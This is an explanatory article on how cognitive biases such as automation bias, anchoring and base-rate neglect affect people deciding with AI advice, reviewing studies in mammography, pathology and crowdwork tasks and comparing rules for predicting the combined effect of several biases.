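# Predicting the combined effects of cognitive biases in AI-assisted decisions

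## Which biases appear in AI-assisted decisions, and how is each measured?

In many workplaces, people now make decisions with an AI system's recommendation on the screen. Breast screening is a well-studied case. A radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, while software marks suspicious areas and suggests a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing and grading breast findings. The radiologist then enters their own category, which helps determine whether the woman comes back for more tests. That entry depends on the software's output, the radiologist's judgement, and the interface and rules that join them, such as whether the suggestion appears before or after the radiologist first looks at the image. Together, these parts form a human-AI decision system.

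Both the software and the person in such a system can make errors. The software's recurring ways of going wrong, such as overlooking small tumours, are called failure modes. Cognitive biases are systematic departures of human judgement from a stated standard, such as correct probability updating. Slips at the end of a long shift count as a bias only if they tend in the same direction each time.

Suppose the software rates an image as suspicious and the radiologist is inclined to disagree. The radiologist shows automation bias if they give the rating more weight than it deserves, and automation neglect if they give it too little weight relative to their own judgement. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which a professional follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from omission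 errors, in which the professional fails to act because the AI gave no prompt.

Other biases do not depend on a person's attitude to machines. Anchoring means adjusting too little from the first value or suggestion seen. The anchor may be the software's category or the radiologist's own first impression, whichever came first. Confirmation bias means seeking evidence for what one already believes, or giving such evidence too much weight. It leads a radiologist who expects a healthy breast to study the reassuring parts of the image and pass quickly over the rest.

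Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common an outcome is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a mammogram that detects 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women, in a population where 1 percent have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive, or about 7 percent, have cancer. Many people, including physicians, estimate a far higher figure, often because they give the 80 percent detection rate instead.

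Signal-dependence neglect, a less familiar bias, is the error of treating the AI's evidence and one's own as independent when they overlap. Its best-known form is correlation neglect. For example, a radiologist and an AI system may examine the same image. If the same bright patch influenced both judgments, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions would be.

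Each bias needs its own experiment, in which the researcher changes the feature that the bias responds to and holds the rest fixed. To test for anchoring, the researcher changes whether people see the advice or the evidence first. To test for base-rate neglect, the researcher changes how common the disease is. Von Felten and colleagues used a simpler method. They told participants in words how common three diseases were, then counted how often participants named each one before seeing any advice. Roughly equal counts would indicate neglect. To test for confirmation bias, a researcher can compare the weight people give to equally reliable advice for and against their existing view. To test for signal-dependence neglect, a researcher can vary how much of the AI's evidence people have already seen.

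### From an unaided judgement to a final one

To study automation bias and automation neglect, researchers need to measure how far advice moves a person's judgement. In the usual design, the participant judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final judgement. If the judgements are numbers, researchers can divide the change in the participant's estimate by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. A radiologist who starts at a 20 percent chance of cancer, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and ends at 30 percent has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the radiologist.

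For right-or-wrong answers, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2023 that is now common. It covers the cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both, and it has four outcomes:

- Correct self-reliance: the first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the person keeps the first answer.
- Over-reliance: the first answer is right, the advice is wrong, and the person switches to the advice.
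- Correct AI reliance: the first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the person switches to the advice.
- Incorrect self-reliance: the first answer is wrong, the advice is right, and the person keeps the first answer.

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their initial answer, out of all cases where that answer was right and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Someone who always chose the correct answer in these cases would score 100 percent on both.

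The invented counts below show how the rates work. A radiologist decides whether to recall each of 100 women for tests. The radiologist alone is right 65 times, and the software alone is right 75 times.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 (correct self-reliance) | 6 (over-reliance) |
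| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 (correct AI reliance) | 10 (incorrect self-reliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 74 | 26 |

Relative self-reliance is 9 out of 15, or 60 percent, and relative AI reliance is 15 out of 25, also 60 percent. The final score of 74 is higher than the radiologist's unaided 65 but just below the software's 75.

The top and bottom rows play no part in either rate. In those 60 cases the radiologist and the software agreed from the start, and the final answer would look the same whether the radiologist deferred to the software, ignored it or never read it. Agreement may raise the radiologist's confidence, but a yes-or-no answer cannot register that. (A person could also abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed. That would be a change of mind, though hardly a case of relying on either party.)

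Leaving these cases in raises apparent over-reliance and lowers apparent under-reliance. Based on final answers alone, the radiologist agreed with wrong advice in 16 of 25 cases, or 64 percent, but had already made the same mistake alone in 10 of those 16. In the 15 cases where wrong advice could have changed a right answer, it did so 6 times, or 40 percent. The radiologist rejected only 10 of 75 correct suggestions, or 13 percent, but all 10 were among the 25 that would have corrected a mistake, a rate of 40 percent.

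Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten judged reliance from final answers, ten applied the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a different scheme that counts a switch from a wrong answer to right advice as "beneficial over-reliance". Rates of over-reliance from different papers may therefore not measure the same thing. The experimental designs varied less, and in 20 of the 22 experiments participants answered before seeing the advice. Answering first may give people an anchor that they would not have in a workplace where the AI's suggestion is on the screen from the beginning.

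Over-reliance in a given case does not prove automation bias either. If the radiologist in the table could not tell good advice from bad, the best policy would be to follow the software every time. That would score 75, one more than the radiologist's own score, with a relative self-reliance of zero. Guo et al. (2024) criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance for being all-or-nothing, and they separate errors that it combines. A person may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or may judge that correctly and then apply a poor rule for when to follow it. The researcher may also have weighted the possible errors wrongly. A radiologist who thinks a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall has good reason to act on a doubtful alarm, and some of those choices will count as over-reliance. The two rates describe behaviour, so a researcher who calls that behaviour biased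 must also state how valuable the advice was.

### What wrong advice does to radiologists and physicians

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested BI-RADS category was correct for all of the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The category was deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40. No working AI produced the suggestions, but the interface appeared to evaluate each image and displayed a heatmap, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

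| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings, right advice | Correct ratings, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed about equally well when the advice was correct, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when given wrong advice. Inexperienced radiologists also followed suggestions that were too high more readily, averaging 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this tendency, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

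The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The percentages compare readings made with right advice and readings made with wrong advice, without an unaided reading of the same images. They therefore cannot be used to separate radiologists misled by the suggestion from those who would have erred anyway, and they are not rates of relative self-reliance. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez accepts the study as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how much harm it does in routine screening.

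The inexperienced group's overall accuracy depends on how often the AI's suggestions are wrong. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the group's two percentages imply about 62 percent correct ratings overall. With 1 wrong suggestion in 20, the same percentages would imply about 77 percent. This projection assumes that radiologists would treat a more reliable system exactly as they treated this one, but they might well come to trust it more and check it less.

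In a smaller experiment that did include an unaided reading, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. These are omission errors, and the comparison with unaided reading isolates the effect of the missing prompts. Sánchez treats the result as provisional because the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately used a test set with a high proportion of errors.

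Both experiments concern images. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) instead covers a language model, in a randomised trial of physicians using OpenAI's 2024 model ChatGPT-4o. According to Sánchez, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model. One group received the model's suggestions unaltered, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. The group with the erroneous suggestions reasoned less accurately. Training did not prevent this, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because there were no untrained physicians for comparison. Like the mammogram study, the trial also had no group without access to advice, so it measures the harm of wrong advice relative to right advice, not relative to none.

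Physicians may also make this kind of mistake when the advice comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

### Predicting the system from its parts

Suppose separate experiments have measured automation bias, anchoring and base-rate neglect in a group of radiologists, and the hospital knows how often its software errs. In the clinic, all of these affect the decision about the same mammogram. The prediction problem is whether the separate measurements are enough to forecast how often the radiologist and the software together reach the right decision. That would require a combination rule, a formula for predicting the joint effect from separately measured effects. A rule that adds the effects will fail wherever there is an interaction, meaning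 that the joint effect of two factors differs, on a stated scale, from the effect expected from each alone.

The simplest inputs to try are the accuracy of the person alone and the accuracy of the AI alone. The invented table shows that these leave a great deal open. If the radiologist keeps every answer that the software confirms, then

final right answers = both right + (relative AI reliance × cases where only the AI was right) + (relative self-reliance × cases where only the person was right)

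which gives 50 + 0.6 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 74. With the unaided scores held at 65 and 75, the total could be anything from 50, if the radiologist always sided with the wrong party, to 90, if the radiologist always sided with the right one. The overlap between their errors matters as well. Keep both rates at 60 percent but let the radiologist and the software never err on the same case, and the total rises to 76. Let the radiologist miss everything that the software misses, and it falls to 71.

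*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper measured differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. These averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because the results varied far more than chance would explain.

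Some of that variation followed a pattern. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues point to one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
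|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A simple average of the two unaided scores would predict 64 percent for the hotel reviews and 77 percent for the birds. Giving the AI's score more weight could reproduce the observed score for the hotel reviews, but no weighted average of 81 and 73 can reach 90. The participants must have accepted the AI's advice more often where they were wrong than where they were right.

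Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Part of the pattern may instead come from a habit of sticking to one's own view. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems studied, and this habit does little harm when their own view is usually the better one. The habit could not have produced the gain on the bird images, though.

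The experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's language models, but a later trial found a similar result. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Sánchez reports that the 50 physicians had a median score of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have prompted the model badly, or anchored on their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial did not measure which of these happened, and a rule for predicting the combined score would require that information.

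Another missing input is whether people find out afterwards if they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and finds that most of the experiments gave no such feedback. Those that did had somewhat better combined results, though this evidence is tentative. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with gains over the better of the human and the AI alone when participants also received feedback, and with losses when they did not. These opposite effects could be one reason Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on average. The comparison cannot establish cause, because the experiments differ in many other ways. If the pattern holds up, a designer who measured the effect of explanations without feedback would get its direction wrong for a workplace where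 people learn how their cases turned out.

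## Are the separately named biases really separate?

A rule for combining biases needs inputs that measure different things. If one experiment on automation bias and another on anchoring record the same behaviour under two names, a rule that adds their results will count that behaviour twice. This can easily happen, because many experiments on AI advice record only whether or how far people moved towards the AI's answer.

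Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 40. A researcher who studies automation bias might conclude that the radiologist trusted the machine too much, while one who studies anchoring might conclude that the AI's figure pulled the estimate upwards. But if the radiologist and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the midpoint is the best estimate available, so the radiologist deferred by a sensible amount.

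Experiments could separate these explanations by varying the order of the advice and the evidence, the stated source of the advice, or the AI's accuracy. A researcher who varies none of these can measure how far people moved, but not why. If anchoring is the cause, the effect should depend on the order. If people overweight advice because it comes from a machine, the same advice should influence them less when they believe a colleague gave it, though in the experiment on physicians that Sánchez cites, wrong advice did similar harm under either label. If people are deferring sensibly, they should defer more to a more accurate AI, provided they know how accurate it is.

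### What agreement with an AI can reveal

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, set out to measure anchoring on an AI's predictions. Their model starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and gives each ingredient an exponent:

final odds = (odds from one's own evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β × (odds before any evidence)^γ

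In Rastogi and colleagues' model, a person with all three exponents at 1 weighs everything correctly. The model represents anchoring as a β above 1 and confirmation bias as a γ above 1. But a β above 1 means too much weight on the AI's output, which is also the definition of automation bias, so the model has one exponent for both anchoring and automation bias.

The researchers recruited 47 people on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk for their first experiment, which involved predicting whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants practised on 15 students and saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction after each attempt. The researchers told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate, and chose practice cases that matched this figure. Participants then judged 36 new students while seeing the AI's predictions, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. In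 eight of these cases, known as probe trials, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. The predictions shown to participants were correct in only 58.3 percent of the 36 cases.

On the probe trials, participants disagreed with the AI 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time reduces anchoring, because people can adjust further from the AI's answer.

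In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) disputes the label by contrasting the experiment with one from 1974. In that study, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel before asking people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25 percent, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45 percent. Any influence from the wheel was a mistake, because a wheel carries no information about the United Nations. An AI's prediction does carry information, and participants in the AI experiment had been given good reason to think it carried a lot.

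Suppose researchers tell a participant that an AI is right 85 percent of the time, when its true accuracy is 58.3 percent. The participant's own reading of a student's record favours "fail" by 4 to 1, but the AI predicts "pass". A participant who believes the researchers should treat that prediction as odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favour of a pass. The combined odds are then 5.7 to 4 for a pass, so the participant should agree with the AI even with every exponent in the model at 1. A researcher who used the true accuracy would value the same prediction at only 1.4 to 1, and would need a β above 4 to explain the agreement. The participant would then look severely anchored, even though they had only believed the accuracy they were told.

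The benchmark the model uses to measure one bias contains another, signal-dependence neglect. Its "rational" decision-maker treats the student's record and the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although the AI made its prediction from that same record. A person who allowed for the overlap would give the AI less weight than this decision-maker does.

The experiment can still show whether time affects disagreement with wrong advice, because each participant worked under all four time limits in random order. More time probably increases disagreement, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. The experiment cannot show how people came to agree with the AI. Collins points out that they may have started from the AI's answer and adjusted too little, or deferred to it unless they saw a clear reason not to. Someone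 with only 10 seconds to read a record has less evidence of their own, which is a fair reason to defer.

A second experiment added a group that worked without the AI. The researchers trained a weaker AI by leaving out three useful facts about each student that participants could see, and again told participants that it was 85 percent accurate. According to Collins, its real accuracy was around 60 percent. The unaided group did better than the aided groups on cases that the AI got wrong, which the researchers took as evidence of harmful anchoring. But the aided groups did better on cases that the AI got right. Collins argues that participants could have avoided all harm from the wrong predictions only by ignoring the AI altogether.

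He suspects that if the AI had really been 85 percent accurate, people would have been criticized for anchoring on it too little. That fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI that outperformed them usually did worse than the AI alone. These participants may still have anchored, but his criticism shows that agreement is poor evidence of anchoring unless the researcher also knows how much agreement the advice deserved.

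### Two measures from the same three numbers

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias and anchoring in the same people. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can miss mutations in samples with too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same 20 with an AI's estimate. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

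Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that cut-off. They counted a case as automation bias if the expert's first, unaided estimate was correct but the second crossed to the wrong side after the expert saw an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7 percent.

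Anchoring was measured as a weight in a regression, which finds the formula that best fits the data. The regression predicted each expert's AI-aided estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55, and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44.

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
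| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Time pressure seems to have strengthened anchoring without changing how often automation bias occurred, but this may not mean the two biases are separate. Both measures come from the same three numbers: the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate. The regression weight used for anchoring reflects how far the experts moved their estimates, while the count used for automation bias reflects whether they crossed a threshold in doing so.

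Suppose an expert correctly estimates that an image has 20 percent tumour cells, and the AI then says 40 percent. An expert who moves 41 percent of the way to the AI's estimate ends at 28.2 percent, which is above the cut-off and counts as one case of automation bias. An expert who moves 48 percent of the way ends at 29.6 percent, a slightly larger error that still counts as one case. If the expert instead starts at 10 percent and the AI says 30 percent, the same two movements end at 18.2 and 19.6 percent, which are below the cut-off and add no cases. Giving the AI's estimate more weight can therefore increase the measured anchoring and the size of the errors without changing the number of automation bias cases.

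The average error in the automation bias cases rose by about 8 points under time pressure, far more than in this example. Chance could explain much of that rise, because each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely.

So the two measures are not independent. Rosbach and colleagues describe anchoring as a facet of automation bias, and they use a single reliance score for both when they examine the effects of experience and confidence. Entering the 7 percent and the 0.44 into a combination rule as separate effects would count the same movement twice.

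It is also unclear whether a weight of 0.44 is too high. Rosbach and colleagues cite a benchmark under which people should move about halfway towards advice that is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate. By that standard, the experts gave the AI slightly too little weight, so what the researchers present as moderate anchoring could equally be described as mild automation neglect. The right weight depends on how accurate the expert and the AI are. If an expert's typical error is 15 points and the AI's errors are unrelated to the expert's, the best weight on the AI is about 0.69 when the AI's typical error is 10 points and 0.36 when it is 20.

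The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the experts' own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have judged well when to follow the AI. But no group judged the images twice without the AI, so the second estimates may have moved towards the truth without its help. For example, an expert who estimated 40 percent on the first day for an image whose true value was 60 percent might have said 60 on a second look anyway. If the AI had also said 60, the calculation would record complete adoption of its advice, even if the expert had not looked at it.

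The count of automation bias has the same weakness, since an estimate close to 25 percent can cross the cut-off on a second look for no particular reason. It also leaves out the benefits of the advice, such as another 29 cases in which an expert moved from the wrong side of the cut-off to the right side in line with correct advice. The average error over all images fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

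### What a remedy changes

Another way to identify a bias is to try to remove it. Suppose a hospital changes its software and its radiologists then follow wrong advice less often. They may have become better at spotting wrong advice, or they may have become warier of all advice, in which case they will also reject more correct advice.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, distinguishes these possibilities. It assumes that each piece of advice looks more or less suspicious to the person who receives it, and that wrong advice tends to look more suspicious than right advice. Sensitivity is the difference between the average suspiciousness of wrong advice and that of right advice, in units of the spread around those averages. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the person rejects the advice.

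The example below assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for both right and wrong advice. The average for right advice is 0, so the average for wrong advice equals the sensitivity.

| | Sensitivity | Threshold | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Remedy A: the person becomes warier | 1 | 0 | 16% | 50% |
| Remedy B: the person becomes more discerning | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

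Both remedies halve over-reliance, so an experimenter who tested only wrong advice would find them equally good. But under remedy A, the person now rejects half of all right advice. If the AI is wrong in a quarter of cases, remedy A raises total mistakes from 31 to about 41 in every 100 cases, while remedy B lowers them to 16.

A researcher who has both error rates can calculate sensitivity directly:

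sensitivity = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. Remedy A gives a sensitivity of 1 − 0 = 1, the same as before. A change in threshold, like over-reliance, does not by itself prove a bias.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, report a large experiment in which both error rates moved. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table came a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to accept the value or flag it as wrong. The researchers had written the values themselves, so they controlled every error. They also varied three features of the task at random:

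- whether participants who flagged a value also had to type in the correct one
- whether the first three values were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10 percent of participants would earn a bonus.

They scored only the last seven tables, of which four had a wrong value and three a right one.

Participants who had to type a correction flagged fewer values, so they accepted more wrong values and rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The typing requirement seems to have raised the threshold for flagging, because participants needed a stronger suspicion to justify the extra work. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would have concluded that the requirement worsened automation bias, and one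 who measured only under-reliance, that it reduced automation neglect.

Neither of the other two changes had a meaningful effect. Seeing three wrong values at the start did not make participants noticeably warier afterwards, which counts against the idea that people anchor on their first impression of an AI, at least in a task this short. The bonus may have failed because participants did not know enough to catch some errors, however hard they tried. They caught 82 percent of values with a wrong digit or similar slip, but only 31 percent of those that broke the task's rules about which emissions to count.

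The time limits in the student experiments produced mixed evidence. Collins observes that in the second experiment, every arrangement that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, and overall performance barely changed, which again suggests a threshold. In the first experiment, extra time raised disagreement on the probe trials, while disagreement on the unaltered cases stayed at around 10 percent. If both results are right, extra time made participants more discerning. However, Collins suspects the 10 percent figure is an error because it seems implausibly low.

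#### Asking for a judgement first

Many designers hope to reduce over-reliance with cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think before they accept advice. Examples include using checklists, delaying the advice, and asking for the person's own answer first.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of asking people for their own answer before showing them an AI's. In their online study, 150 people read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also assessed each case and was wrong about the last one. One group gave their own judgement and then confirmed or modified the AI's assessment. The other group did these steps in reverse order. The table shows the share of correct answers in the case where the AI was wrong.

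| | Own judgement first | AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement without the AI's assessment on the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision with the AI's assessment on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The gap in the top row shows how much the wrong assessment influenced people, because only the second group had seen it by then. The bottom row is a better test of the remedy. Once the first group saw the assessment, much of its advantage disappeared, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

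In the two cases where the AI was right, by contrast, 63.2 percent of those who had already seen its assessment judged both correctly, compared with 35.1 percent of those who had not. Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 260 people, nine cases and a finer scale for people's own judgements. Wrong assessments again made those judgements less accurate, but right assessments no longer made a significant difference. With the AI's assessment on the screen, 31.3 percent of the group that judged first were correct in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5 percent of the group that saw the assessment first.

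The rate of automation bias in the first experiment also depends heavily on what counts as following the AI. Of the 150 participants, 25 endorsed the wrong assessment, 58 gave the correct answer, and 67 chose "medium". The rate was 17 percent if only those who endorsed the wrong assessment count, but 61 percent if everyone who failed to reach the correct answer does.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, participants who had answered before seeing its advice followed it less and performed better. In another, by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and those who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. Higher overall accuracy is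 better evidence than lower over-reliance alone, because people who reject good and bad advice alike will often be no more accurate.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice may also introduce a different bias. *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (De Brito Duarte and Campos) argues from earlier literature, without new data, that people who answer first may anchor on their own answer, then accept advice that agrees with it too readily and dismiss advice that does not. Among the participants who judged first in the criminal cases, the share with the correct answer fell from 66.2 to 43.2 percent after they saw the wrong assessment, so many of them did not hold firmly to their first answer. If such anchoring does occur elsewhere, it will reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance, just as a change of threshold would.

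### Whether the same people carry both biases

Even when two biases are truly separate, their averages may not be enough to predict decisions, because it matters whether the same people have both. Suppose 100 radiologists assess a woman whose chance of cancer is 10 percent. Thirty of them add 10 points because they give the AI's alarm too much weight, and thirty add 10 points because they neglect how rare cancer is. A radiologist with both biases arrives at 30 percent. (Biases that push in opposite directions raise further questions.)

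| Who has the biases | Both | One | Neither | Average estimate | Recalls if the cut-off is 25% | Recalls if the cut-off is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 0 | 60 | 40 | 16% | 0 | 60 |
| People at random | 9 | 42 | 49 | 16% | 9 | 51 |
| The same people | 30 | 0 | 70 | 16% | 30 | 30 |

Each bias is equally common in every row, and the average estimate is always 16 percent. A forecast based on the "average radiologist" would therefore be no recalls with a 25 percent cut-off and 100 with a 15 percent cut-off. The actual number depends on how often the same people have both biases. If it takes two biases to push an estimate past the cut-off, errors are most frequent when the same people have both. If one bias is enough, errors are most frequent when different people have them.

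Researchers must test the same people for several biases to find out which row describes a real group. Economists including Stango and Zinman, and Dean and Ortoleva, have done this for biases in economic choices. Those biases differ from the ones in AI-assisted decisions, so their correlations may not carry over.

Each bias must also be measured with a separate test. If a researcher computed an anchoring weight and an automation bias count for each pathologist from the same estimates, the two scores would tend to rise together even if the pathologists had only one bias. But when each person completes only a few trials, random variation in the scores can hide a real correlation.

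Beck and colleagues avoided the first problem by surveying attitudes to AI a week before the emissions task, and 1,230 participants completed both. Those who were more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong values, rejected more right ones, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues regard scepticism as an advantage for this kind of work. But four of the seven scored values were wrong, so rejecting every value would have earned a score of 57 percent, and accepting every value 43 percent. The sceptics may simply have had a lower threshold for rejecting values, which would have helped because most of the values were wrong. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the same habit could make them less accurate than less sceptical people.

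Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In their model, the least and most experienced groups differed by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. If experience also reduces base-rate neglect, the two biases would tend to occur in the same, less experienced people, and the bottom row of the table would be closer to the truth. Neither research team tested its participants separately for a second bias, so we can't tell from their results whether the two biases occur together. A forecast for the 100 radiologists based only on the average rate of each bias could be no more precise than 0 to 30 recalls with the higher cut-off, or 30 to 60 with the lower one.

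## What rule would combine separate measurements into a prediction?

Even when two biases are separate and a researcher knows who has them, predicting their joint effect takes a formula. Suppose bias A (say, anchoring on the software's suggestion) and bias B (say, base-rate neglect) both push a hospital's radiologists towards unnecessary recalls. The radiologists make the wrong recall decision in 10 percent of cases when neither bias is at work, in 20 percent when only A is, and in 30 percent when only B is, but nobody has measured the error rate when both are.

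At least five combination rules are plausible. In the table, p0 is the error rate with no bias, pA is the rate with only bias A, and pB is the rate with only bias B.

| Rule | Formula for the joint error rate | Calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the changes in error rate | p0 + (pA − p0) + (pB − p0) | 10 + 10 + 20 | 40% |
| Multiply the risk ratios | p0 × (pA/p0) × (pB/p0) | 10 × 2 × 3 | 60% |
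| Add on the log-odds scale | log-odds(pA) + log-odds(pB) − log-odds(p0) | −1.39 − 0.85 + 2.20 = −0.04 | 49% |
| Treat the biases as independent causes | 1 − (1 − pA) × (1 − pB) / (1 − p0) | 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.9 | 38% |
| Let the strongest bias decide | the larger of pA and pB | 30 | 30% |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. An error rate of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Bias A multiplies those odds by 2.25 and bias B by 3.86, which gives combined odds of about 27 to 28, or an error rate of 49 percent.

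The same three measurements therefore support any forecast from 30 to 60 percent. To choose between the rules, the hospital needs some idea of how the biases cause errors.

### What each rule assumes

Suppose the same 100 cases are run under every condition, and a bias can turn a right decision into a wrong one but never the reverse. With no bias, 10 decisions are wrong. Bias A alone makes 10 more wrong, and bias B alone makes 20 more wrong.

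Addition is correct if the biases cause errors in different cases and never jointly cause an error that neither would cause alone. If they strike independently among the 90 cases that would otherwise go right, they overlap in about two by chance, and total errors fall from 40 to 38. (Multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 without dividing by 0.9 would give an error rate of 44 percent, because that counts the ten unrelated errors twice.) If bias B affects every case that bias A does, the total is 30, the same as when only the strongest bias counts.

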